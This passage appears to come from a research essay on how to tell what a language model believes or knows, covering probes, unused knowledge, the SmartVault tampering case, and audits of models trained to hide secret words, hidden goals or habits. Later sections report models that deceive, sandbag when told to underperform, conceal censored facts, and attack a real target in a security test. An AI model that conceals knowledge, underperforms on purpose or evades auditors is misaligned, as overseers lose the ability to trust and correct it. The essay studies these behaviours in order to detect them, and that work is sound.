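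Meeting the standards may also not be enough to show that a state is a belief rather than, say, a desire. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common method in which researchers list what beliefs, desires and intentions do according to common sense, and call an internal state a belief if it does only what beliefs do. It argues that this method runs into trouble in standard cases, and that interpretability needs to take behaviour into account. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise examine both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

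### Regularities with no mechanism of their own

Attributing a belief to a system may help predict it even if no part of the system corresponds to that belief. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves and opens an attack by the piece behind it. An opponent who notices this habit can use it to predict the program's moves. But the program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks. It may only search through possible moves and choose the one that leads to the best positions, so each discovered attack results from a separate search.

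The habit can easily be a real pattern. Suppose the program has 30 legal moves, one of which is a discovered attack, and plays the discovered attack 80% of the time in such positions. Knowing the habit reduces the bits we need to encode its move from 4.9 to an average of 1.7, a saving of about 3.2 bits each time. A researcher who insisted on finding a discovered-attack feature before accepting the pattern would miss a good prediction.

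*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) applies this to models that plan to deceive. Calling a model deceptive is an *intentional* description, because deception involves beliefs about what other people think. Research on a model's internals mostly produces *algorithmic* descriptions of how the model carries out a task. Angelou and Smith say that many researchers implicitly assume each belief or intention corresponds to one internal variable. Some examples fit this assumption, such as a direction in a model's activations that reliably makes it refuse a request.

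A state such as deceiving someone might also consist of several simpler states, each with its own mechanism, or a model might store the same fact in several ways and use different ones for different wordings. In the hardest case, the state is *tacit*: it appears in the behaviour of the whole system, like a glider in the Game of Life, and no variable stands for it. Looking for its location would then be like the mistake of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and libraries and asks where the University is.

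Angelou and Smith do not claim that language models work this way. They recommend breaking strategic deception into abilities that researchers can study separately, such as modelling oneself, modelling the user and pursuing a goal for a long time. If some of these abilities turn out to be tacit, researchers might train a classifier to recognise when a model is using them, even without fully understanding how they work.

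One reader objected in the comments that this requires too much before work can begin. They argued that even if a belief involves the whole network, locating it in one half would be progress, and that a detector that works for some beliefs would be valuable. Smith agreed that a general theory isn't needed first, and that training a probe on labelled examples of some bad behaviour might not require solving the problem. But someone has to decide what the model believes before labelling an example as a lie.

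The reader also suggested that plain facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, do seem to have simple correspondences. A detector could then catch a model that believes one thing and says another, which would cover every case of strategic deception. Smith doubted that this would extend to judgements such as "this safeguard is adequate", which a model may have to work out on the spot. He also thought a model could mislead people without lying, by telling them what they want to hear regardless of whether it is true.

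Tacit beliefs would be a problem in the SmartVault case for any method that relies on finding a feature. The predictor's behaviour might be best described by saying that it knows about the tampering, even though no feature tracks the tampering. Dennett's test would then credit the predictor with this knowledge. Christiano and colleagues' conditions would not clearly do so, because they require some feature of the predictor's computation to track the fact. However, Dennett's test does not provide a way to build a reporter that could read the belief.

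### Beliefs that change with the prompt

People usually keep their beliefs when the subject changes, but language models are less stable. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. It gave up the claim only when they presented convincing evidence or used prompts similar to those that break a model's safety rules. The researchers think the instructions may really have changed what the model believed about itself.

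The result was different when a prompt told the model that it was a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House and had to answer to the President after a security breach. Gemini assured the President that everything was secure and included stage directions about its rigid posture. When the experimenters used prompts of this type and then told models to stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models almost always gave their real identity. When asked who would be likely to write such a prompt, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

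In both cases the model said something false about itself or its situation. That answer alone does not distinguish a changed belief from an act, but the follow-up question does. Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was just obeying its instructions when it insisted it was Qwen, but telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and two colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to test more than one run. In a game of twenty questions, a model may say that it has thought of an object and then answer every question consistently. If we regenerate the turn where it reveals the object, it may name a different one that also fits all its earlier answers. "It is thinking of a violin" fits one run perfectly but fails across repeated runs. The model had not settled on an object, unless it had written one down in hidden reasoning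 that we kept fixed.

Developers face an added difficulty because a chat model's actions are mostly talk. We can catch a person whose actions contradict their words, but if a model says opposite things in two conversations, it isn't obvious which statement to treat as the action. Smith and colleagues hope that models which write code and use tools will give clearer evidence. They add that we know much less about a model's desires than about an animal's, which leaves two parts of the triad of belief, desire and action uncertain at once.

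### Implanted facts and historical characters

Researchers can also try to give a model a false belief and test how deeply the model holds it. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on many invented documents from a world where some false claim is true. They measured depth by checking whether the model used the claim in problems several steps removed from it, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether probes gave similar results for the claim and for things the model really knew.

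Prompting the models or directly editing their weights did not implant deep beliefs. Training them on documents often did, by all three measures. It worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. The models gave up these claims more easily and represented them differently from facts they knew.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, adapted these tests to historical characters. A model playing Darwin should accept that the luminiferous aether transmits light, a false claim that people of his time believed. They wrote 120 such statements for each of 15 characters, along with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

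They then tried several ways of producing a character. A prompt describing the character alone made Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, answer every question about its identity in character, but the probes' readings changed little. They also trained the model, either on 300 in-character answers or through fuller *character training*, which included descriptions of itself written as the character. For comparison, they used *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They tested the misaligned model on other falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities.

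One test of whether a model would stand by a claim was to put the claim into its own previous answer and then tell it that many experts disagreed. A separate test was to ask the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
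| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers gave its identity in character 98% of the time, but usually abandoned the character's beliefs when challenged. Here the behavioural tests and the probes both indicated that the beliefs were shallow. A careful interpretationist would not have attributed the character's beliefs to the model on the strength of its first answers, because an interpretation also has to predict what the model does when challenged.

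After character training, the behavioural evidence and the probe results agree less. This model stood by its claims slightly more often than the misaligned one, but the probes registered less than half the shift. An interpretationist could say it had come to believe most of the claims, while a representationalist might say it had mainly learned to defend them. The comparison is rough because the two models faced different claims. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their probes may detect something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. If so, a small shift would not show that the model's beliefs had stayed the same.

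### Telling a model that its target is real

Suppose a model attacks a real software project during a security test. The testers replay the scenario many times, and in some runs they tell the model that its target is a real person with no connection to the test. It attacks just as often in those runs. When the testers ask it separately about attacking, it usually answers that doing so would be harmful.

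Three interpretations predict the same rate of attacks with and without the warning that the target was a real person. The model may have known it was harming a real person and gone ahead, it may have disbelieved the warning and taken the scenario for an exercise, or it may have pursued its task without the information affecting its choices. If the rates are equal, knowing which runs contained the warning doesn't help us predict whether the model will attack, so attributing to it the belief that its target was real saves no bits in describing its behaviour.

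The model's separate answers support a different belief, that an attack of this kind would be harmful. Attributing that belief helps predict what the model says when asked, but not what it does during the task. On Smith and colleagues' definition, the model has the belief to some extent, more so when answering questions than when acting. To apply Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, we would want to know whether the state behind those answers was active during the attack and influenced it.

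The replay is the sort of test Smith and colleagues recommend, but its result is hard to interpret unless we know the warning changed what the model believed. Researchers could check whether the model acts on other information given in the same way, such as a changed deadline. If it does, general distrust of the prompt becomes a less likely explanation, though the model might still doubt the statement about its target. Researchers could also offer an equally good but harmless way to complete the task. A model that believed the target was real and cared even slightly about harm should then choose the harmless way more often after the warning.

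Suppose a newer model attacks less often in the same replay, and more often writes that it is being tested. It may care more about harm, or it may hold back because it believes somebody is watching. We can't tell which from the lower rate of attacks, and the two interpretations predict different behaviour when the model thinks nobody is watching.

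## Knowledge that a model holds but does not use

A network can carry *idle knowledge*, which is information that people can read from its internals but that has no effect on its outputs. Suppose that cell 2 of the cup-game model, instead of changing at random, stays on throughout any game played in the morning and off throughout any other game. Someone who examined the cells could tell whether it was morning, but nothing else in the model depends on cell 2, so this information does not affect the outputs.

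Dennett's test gives us no reason to say that the model believes it is morning. Picking out the cell and stating which state means "morning" takes 4.3 bits, and each answer still takes 0.47 bits to encode. Including the belief therefore makes the description 4.3 bits longer, however long the record is.

The result changes if the data include the cells. Anyone who knows the time of day can then predict cell 2, which saves one bit per game. Mentioning the time therefore makes the description shorter from the fifth game onwards. But tree rings record dry summers in the same way, and trees have no beliefs, so this saving is not evidence of a belief.

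### The map on the sinking ship

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asked what it means, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to build up in part of a closed system. He wanted a test that examines an AI's internals directly, because an AI trying to deceive people could give false answers and even lose bets on purpose.

Flint considered *mutual information*, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, as a measure of knowledge. He rejected it because nearly everything has some. Light that bounces off people and strikes a rock alters electrons in the rock, so the rock carries information about human affairs. Counting only digital states, such as the zeros and ones in a computer's memory, excludes the rock. But a video camera that records constantly would then have more knowledge than a person, even though the person is far better at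 modeling the world and acting on those models.

The same problem arises when mutual information is used to measure what a language model knows. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls a model's hidden states, the activations it computes from a text, a "functionally lossless copy" of that text. If so, the hidden states have full mutual information with everything the text determines. Suppose a prompt contains a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two primes. The number determines the primes, so by this measure the model knows them, although finding them would take far more computation than the model performs.

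In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint then tried to define knowledge by its effect on action. He imagines a go-kart that uses a camera to plan its turns. If we froze the world as the kart entered a right turn and swapped in a left turn, the kart would take the left turn worse than if it had been approaching a left turn from the start, because it had already begun to act on its camera images. A simpler kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall would do equally well either way. The drop in performance measures how much the first kart had learned. Adding a data recorder to the simple kart would not change its driving, so by this measure the recorder adds no knowledge.

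In Flint's counterexample, a ship mapping a coastline sinks before anyone uses the map, so nobody's actions ever depend on it. Yet a visitor on board would have seen an accurate map taking shape, and Flint thought it would be strange to deny that this was knowledge. He concluded that we should be able to recognise knowledge that nobody uses or, if we can't, understand why.

One reader objected that the same argument applies to the data recorder, since we could retrieve it and find accurate recordings. This reader thought the map and the recorder differ only in how much computation someone needs to do before steering by them. That difference matters for the practical problem behind Flint's work. In the discussion of *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, he said he might switch off a robot vacuum that had unexpectedly acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology,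 but would worry less about one that had only recorded videos of people.

### What the system would have done

An interpretationist can answer Flint by pointing out that an interpretation also covers what a system would do in other circumstances. The ship's crew never sail that coast again, but they would have steered around the rocks on their map if the storm had missed them. They have a disposition that nothing has triggered, like the fragility of a glass that nobody drops. Flint replied to a similar suggestion by supposing that the storm was certain to destroy the ship. This does not seem to help him, because a glass locked in a safe is still fragile. With a language model, developers can check such dispositions directly by running the same weights on a question nobody has asked before.

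In principle, the test can also handle information that a model uses only on rare inputs. Suppose a feature affects the output on one input in a million. If stating the corresponding belief takes 100 bits and saves five bits each time the feature affects the output, 21 such inputs are enough to make the description shorter. However, a developer with 100,000 test inputs has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one such input, and could easily mistake the feature for information the model never uses.

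If a feature, such as cell 2, affects no output on any input, the interpretationist must say that it corresponds to no belief. We could connect cell 2 to an output, which would then show whether it was morning. But if we may alter the system, we could also connect the data recorder to the kart's steering through a program that works out the shape of the track. With enough apparatus, we could even get information about passers-by from the rock. Appealing to what the system would have done stops being useful when the alteration supplies the ability to use the information. We could count the bits in the alteration, but this gives only a difference of degree, with no obvious cutoff.

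Training produces intermediate cases. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that, early in training, a Pythia model's hidden states showed whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before its output layer expressed this. In another test, feeding hidden states from step 256 of training into the output layer from step 1,000 lowered the prediction loss by 1.5 nats per word piece. The model at step 256 had no disposition to use this extra information, but it needed only a different output layer to do so.

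A model can also use information without changing its most likely answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures how much information a model's choice contains about the right answer, and divides that by how much its hidden state contains. A ratio near zero suggests that the model has the information and ignores it. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows with an example why we should also look at the model's probabilities. A label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the hidden state contains it. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −2 if the label is 0 and −1 if it is 1. Answer 0 is always the most likely, so the ratio is zero, but the model still uses the label, because it gives answer 1 a higher probability when the label is 1.

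Its top answer is therefore always 0, and the ratio is zero. But if we convert the scores to probabilities in the usual way and sample from them, the model answers 1 about 12% of the time when the label is 0 and 27% when it is 1. Knowing the label saves about 0.026 bits per sampled answer. If a belief about the label takes ten bits to state, attributing it to the model would make the description shorter after about 380 answers.

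### Removing information to see whether a model uses it

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense, with models trained on tasks that did not. When the models learned their word representations from scratch, probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

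In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT, an early language model, to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, deleted the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

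| Property | Commonest label | Probe | Words right before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2% | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

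A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses the information the probe finds. The probe for the start of a phrase beat guessing by 26 percentage points, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing information about named entities lowered it by 11 points, although the probe for them beat guessing by only seven.

Deleting directions can also remove other information that lies along them. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the property back to the model in a separate input and retraining the final step. This restored the accuracy for most properties, so the loss of the property could account for the drop. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tests methods that remove the target information more precisely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removing information shows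 whether a model needs it, while copying activations from another input can show whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

Showing that a model does not use information is harder than showing that it does. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, or it may use them in a way that no linear probe detects. The result also depends on the task. The figures above come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the experimenters hid the word, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%.

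*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) describes a similar test on small networks that had learned to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply each bracket was nested and how far it was from its partner in the nested structure. Deleting the directions that encoded either had almost no effect. But blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

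When Sharma and colleagues intervened in the calculation that decides where attention goes, they found that the directions for depth and distance took part in it, although the earlier result had suggested that the model did not use them. A removal experiment that has no effect shows only that the model does not need the information at that place, on those inputs.

### How easily a probe extracts information

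Flint's reader distinguished the map from the data recorder by how much work it took to use each one. Voita and Titov (2020) measured something similar in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, two people both have a model's activations, and one wants to send the other a label for each word. She can send a probe and corrections for its errors, which together form a two-part code. Mutual information limits how many bits the activations can save on the labels, but it doesn't count the bits needed to send the probe.

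Voita and Titov used ELMo, a 2018 language model, to compare real parts of speech with a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising the tags. Sending the labels without using the activations would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
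|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the real tags took far fewer bits. In layer 1, accuracy differed by less than six points, while the number of bits differed more than fivefold.

Voita and Titov obtained similar results without sending a probe. The sender and receiver each train the same kind of probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next batch, so the total message is short if the probe learns from few examples. Both methods penalise a probe that computes most of the answer itself, much as Millhouse's criterion penalises a long mapping.

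Even so, a short code does not show that information is ready for use. A short program can factor any number by trying every divisor, so the two primes in the prompt would seem easy to extract if we measured only length. A limit on the probe's running time would exclude such a program. A short code also does not show that the model uses the information, since a simple linear probe could find the starts of phrases in BERT.

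### Facts that language models encode but fail to state

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much more knowledge language models encode than they express. They asked each of three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then paired right answers with wrong ones, and defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

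Three external scores used only the model's output probabilities: how likely it was to produce the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and how likely it was to say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had read the question and answer. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by an average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

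For example, when asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", almost zero. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

Some of these perfect rankings may be luck. The bus question had only six candidate answers, two of them correct, and a random order would put both correct ones on top one time in 15. Luck can't explain the probe's consistent advantage over the external scores across all the questions. But the probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions and the external scores were not, so part of the gap may reflect what the probe learned about which answers tend to be right.

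*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states reveal more about whether its own answers are correct than another model's hidden states do. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5%. Without this restriction, the study found no such evidence of private knowledge.

Even if the models do encode these facts, they may also use them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' answers. They counted a fact as encoded if a model usually supplied it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly. Two of the questions reversed the order of the fact. For instance, a model may answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail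 to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models encoded but did not know directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. An interpretationist can describe such knowledge as a disposition to state a fact in some contexts but not others.

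A helpful context may also supply part of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first word piece of the correct answer. This hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers with at least two word pieces. But when a model ranked the correct first piece below a thousand others, it gave that piece a probability of less than 1 in 1,000, so the hint supplied at least ten bits of information. The hint corrected less than a third of these errors, compared with about two-thirds when the piece was the model's second to fifth choice.

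To separate the models' knowledge from the hint's effect, Sok and colleagues compared correct first pieces with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct pieces more confidently, which suggests that they recognised them. Most of the errors that the hint corrected also disappeared when the models reasoned for themselves. These errors are mostly failures of recall, so they differ from cell 2, which no prompt could bring into use.

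### Whether a test of knowledge should count idle information

Christiano and colleagues' criteria exclude cell 2, because a feature has to lower the model's loss by tracking the fact. The criteria also give little support to the claim that Gemma knew who makes the bus when it answered "BMW". Some feature may link the B58 to Volvo and help Gemma predict other texts, but the criteria also require such a feature to improve the model's output on the particular input. Gemma's answer would have done better if BMW had made the bus. These criteria are not necessary conditions, so they allow that Gemma knew the fact in a weaker sense.

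Excluding information that a model holds but does not use is the right result if we want to know what its predictions depend on. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor also receives sound from the room, and its hidden state keeps a copy of the sound of breaking glass, but its predictions of the footage never depend on that sound. A reporter that told the owners about the sound would be useful, but they could learn the same thing by playing the recording. A reporter that left the sound out would not misrepresent why the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond.

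We also have less reason to trust idle information. If the predictor relies on a feature that tracks tampering, errors in that feature make its predictions worse, and training tends to correct them. An idle feature gets no such correction because its errors don't affect the predictions. If cell 2 started to come on in the evening, the model's answers and loss would stay the same.

Excluding unused knowledge is a defect if we want to know what a model could soon do. A robot vacuum's unused model of human psychology might need only a little more training before it affected what the vacuum did, as the early Pythia model needed only a different output layer. A developer who found this information with a probe would not learn why the vacuum behaves as it does now, but could estimate how close the vacuum was to using the information. Voita and Titov's second method gives a rough estimate, because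 it measures how quickly a new probe learns to extract the information.

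## Knowledge that a model conceals

Unlike idle knowledge, concealed knowledge can affect what a model does, but the model shapes its outputs so as not to reveal it. Philosophers have long used cases of concealment to argue against theories that define the mind by behaviour. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or grit their teeth. They still say, in a pleasant voice, that they are in pain. Their successors, the "super-super-spartans", pretend not to know the word "pain", though each may be thinking that a scream would disgrace the family.

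Putnam compared pain to polio. Doctors first recognised the disease by its symptoms and later found the virus that causes them. They could then diagnose polio in somebody with none of the textbook symptoms. Pain likewise normally causes wincing, and a cause can be present without its usual effects.

*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* argues on behaviourists' behalf that they never required people in pain to moan, only that pain should make some discoverable difference to how people are disposed to behave. Interpretationists can say this more easily, because an interpretation assigns desires along with beliefs. A spartan who is in pain and wants to hide it might still pull his hand off a hot stove sooner than someone who feels nothing, at least when he is alone. But Putnam stipulates that no overt behaviour reveals the super-super-spartans' pain. If we accept this, the shortest description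 of what they do leaves out their pain, and by Dennett's test they don't believe they are in pain.

### Wrong answers as evidence of knowledge

Concealment often produces a detectable pattern. If a model answers 100 four-option questions and gets every one wrong, the probability of that result from guessing is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about one in three trillion. Recording the result therefore takes about 41 bits if we assume the model is guessing, but none if we assume it knows the answers and avoids them, because that assumption already predicts every answer will be wrong. If the second assumption takes 20 more bits to state than the first, it gives the shorter total description from the 49th wrong answer onwards.

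A model could also be wrong every time without hiding anything, for example by reading each option's letter one place too low. It would still base its answers on the right ones, so it would have the knowledge.

Clinicians use the same reasoning to catch patients who fake memory loss. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried it on three small open models, with 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Guessing would score 10%. When told to underperform deliberately, the models didn't score significantly below that in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. When told to pick the option least likely to be right, Qwen scored between 2.4% and 12%, and Phi between 3% and 8.4%. These two models could evidently avoid right answers, but telling them to do badly didn't make them do so.

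The third model, Llama, did change its behaviour when told to underperform. It chose E or F more than half the time, and in physics it scored 33 percentage points higher than usual on questions where E was the right answer. The spread of its answers over the ten letters shrank from 3.2 bits per answer to 2.6. A preference for E and F explains much of this without any reference to the right answers, so the saving in bits is no evidence that Llama was avoiding the right answers.

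A score far below chance is therefore good evidence of knowledge, but a score at or above chance is not evidence of ignorance. Cacioli notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), shuffles the options to test whether a model's answers follow the letters or the content. It warns that such signs may not appear in a more sophisticated model.

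### How many slips it takes

Outside multiple-choice tests, a model can deny that it knows something. Suppose a model's secret is one of 1,000 common nouns. "It knows the word and conceals it" and "it has no secret word" both predict a denial, so denials don't favour either interpretation. Their predictions differ only when the model slips. If the first predicts when slips tend to happen and gives the word a 90% probability on those occasions, while the second gives it one in 1,000, the first encodes each slip in about 9.8 fewer bits (log₂(0.9/0.001)).

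Suppose again that the concealment takes 20 extra bits to state. Two slips save 19.6 bits and three save 29.4, so the interpretation that includes concealment becomes the shorter one at the third slip. With no slips, the shorter interpretation is that the model doesn't know the word, and a million more denials won't change that. Someone who applies the test to that record will conclude that the model has no such belief, which is worse than having no evidence.

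Dennett could reply that the pattern includes what the model would do in circumstances nobody has tried. If it would let the word slip in some of them, it knows the word, although observers can't yet tell. Only a model that would never let the word slip or use it for anything must count as ignorant of it.

Some models conceal knowledge even though no researcher set out to make them do so. Chinese developers train their open models to censor politically sensitive topics. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such topics and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model. The Qwen models often refused or stated falsehoods, but occasionally they answered correctly, for instance on the treatment of the Uyghurs. This happened as often as it did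 partly because the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully to questions that they always refused.

A model that occasionally answers correctly might be unsure of the facts rather than hiding them. But guessing would rarely produce details such as the "Tank Man" photograph of the Tiananmen protests. The censored models could also judge whether their own responses were false almost as well as an uncensored model could. All this evidence is behavioural. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and needed less compute.

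### The vault across many actions

The SmartVault's predictor doesn't conceal anything in its predictions, since training rewards it only for predicting the footage accurately. But we can't tell from a single doctored image whether it knows of the tampering, because "it believes the diamond is safe" and "it believes the camera is showing a false picture of the diamond" both predict that image. The first description is also shorter.

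The developers may not know how to disconnect the false picture, but they can add a simpler action to the end of the sequence, such as switching off the lights. If the predictor believes that the camera shows the room, it should predict a dark image, and if it believes that the camera is stuck on a false picture, it should predict a bright one. Suppose each interpretation gives its own expected image a probability of 99%. Each time the predicted image is bright, the tampering interpretation saves log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. If that interpretation takes 20 more bits to state, it becomes the shorter description after four such variations. The developers only need to know what a working camera would show. A better false picture would leave them fewer variations to use.

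Concealment arises if the developers attach a reporter that turns out to be the human simulator. If we judged the system by its answers alone, we would conclude that it believes the diamond is safe. To describe both the answers and the predicted footage, we have to say that the system has kept track of the tampering and reports what a viewer would conclude. Here too, the belief we attribute to the system depends on which data we consider.

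The predictor's internals could be used to tell the two beliefs apart even when both lead to the same predicted image. Christiano and colleagues consider a version of the vault where the predictor uses a Bayes net. They point out that if tampering is the reason for the predicted image, it must affect the probabilities of the net's variables. Those probabilities therefore differ between the two cases.

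### Models that researchers trained to keep a secret

To test whether a model's behaviour or its internals better reveal a secret, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. For *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gives hints about one secret noun but never says it or confirms a correct guess. The noun never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from hints.

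The researchers tried each method ten times on each model. They examined the models' internals with a sparse autoencoder, some of whose features correspond to words, and with the *logit lens*, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predictions of the next word.

| Method | Evidence used | Models whose word it found at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | Behaviour | 0% |
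| Elaborate trick questions | Behaviour | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, before the game | Behaviour | 15% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns | Behaviour | 70% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | Behaviour | 95% |
| Logit lens, best guess | Internals | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, best guess | Internals | 35% |
| Logit lens, best five guesses | Internals | 75% |
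| Sparse autoencoder, best five guesses | Internals | 55% |

The best method was in effect Dennett's, because the second model looked for the word that best explained the hints, which is also the shortest description of what they have in common. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight, because a model that was hiding a goal wouldn't give hints.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), from the same team, adds two subtler secrets. One model follows an instruction it receives in code but won't reveal what the instruction is. Another gives advice suited to the user's gender but denies knowing that gender. These models make few slips when concealing their knowledge, but a model can't use hidden knowledge for long without providing evidence of it. Suppose 90% of the second model's either-or recommendations fit a woman. Each then takes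 0.47 bits to encode on average, instead of one. The description "it knows that the user is a woman and denies it" takes 20 extra bits to state, and the shorter encoding makes up for them after 38 recommendations.

Small language models acted as auditors and tried to guess the secrets. When the models keeping the secrets faced direct questions, the most successful methods again relied on those models' behaviour. Starting the model's answer for it, or having it write the user's side of the conversation, let the auditors succeed more than 90% of the time with the coded instruction and the user's gender. Neither method did well with the secret noun. Information from the models' internals also helped the auditors, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, so its activations during the refusal may contain no sign of the secret.

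They also found that the training could make a model's internals look more informative than they were. For an earlier draft, they trained the noun and gender models only on conversations related to the secret, which pushed the activations towards the secret all the time. Once they mixed in ordinary conversations, the methods that read internals did much worse.

A hidden habit is harder to find than a hidden word, because the auditor doesn't know what kind of thing to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 habits, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. At first, many of the models admitted to their habits when asked, which suggests that they knew about them. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and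 made ten guesses about its habit each time.

The auditor found the habit in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best tool, which has another model write many different texts for the target to continue. The three best tools all relied on the target's outputs. Tools that read or altered internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned their habits from documents, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The internals may still have contained the information, because the auditor sometimes had useful evidence from a tool and failed to turn it into the right guess.

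Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an audit in which auditors did better with a new tool for reading a model's internals. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. In Dennett's terms, the motivation is a compact pattern in the habits. If each of fifty habits takes 15 bits to describe, listing them all takes 750 bits, while a motivation that accounts for them all might take 40. But an auditor has to think of the motivation first, and auditors without the tool did so less than 3% of the time.

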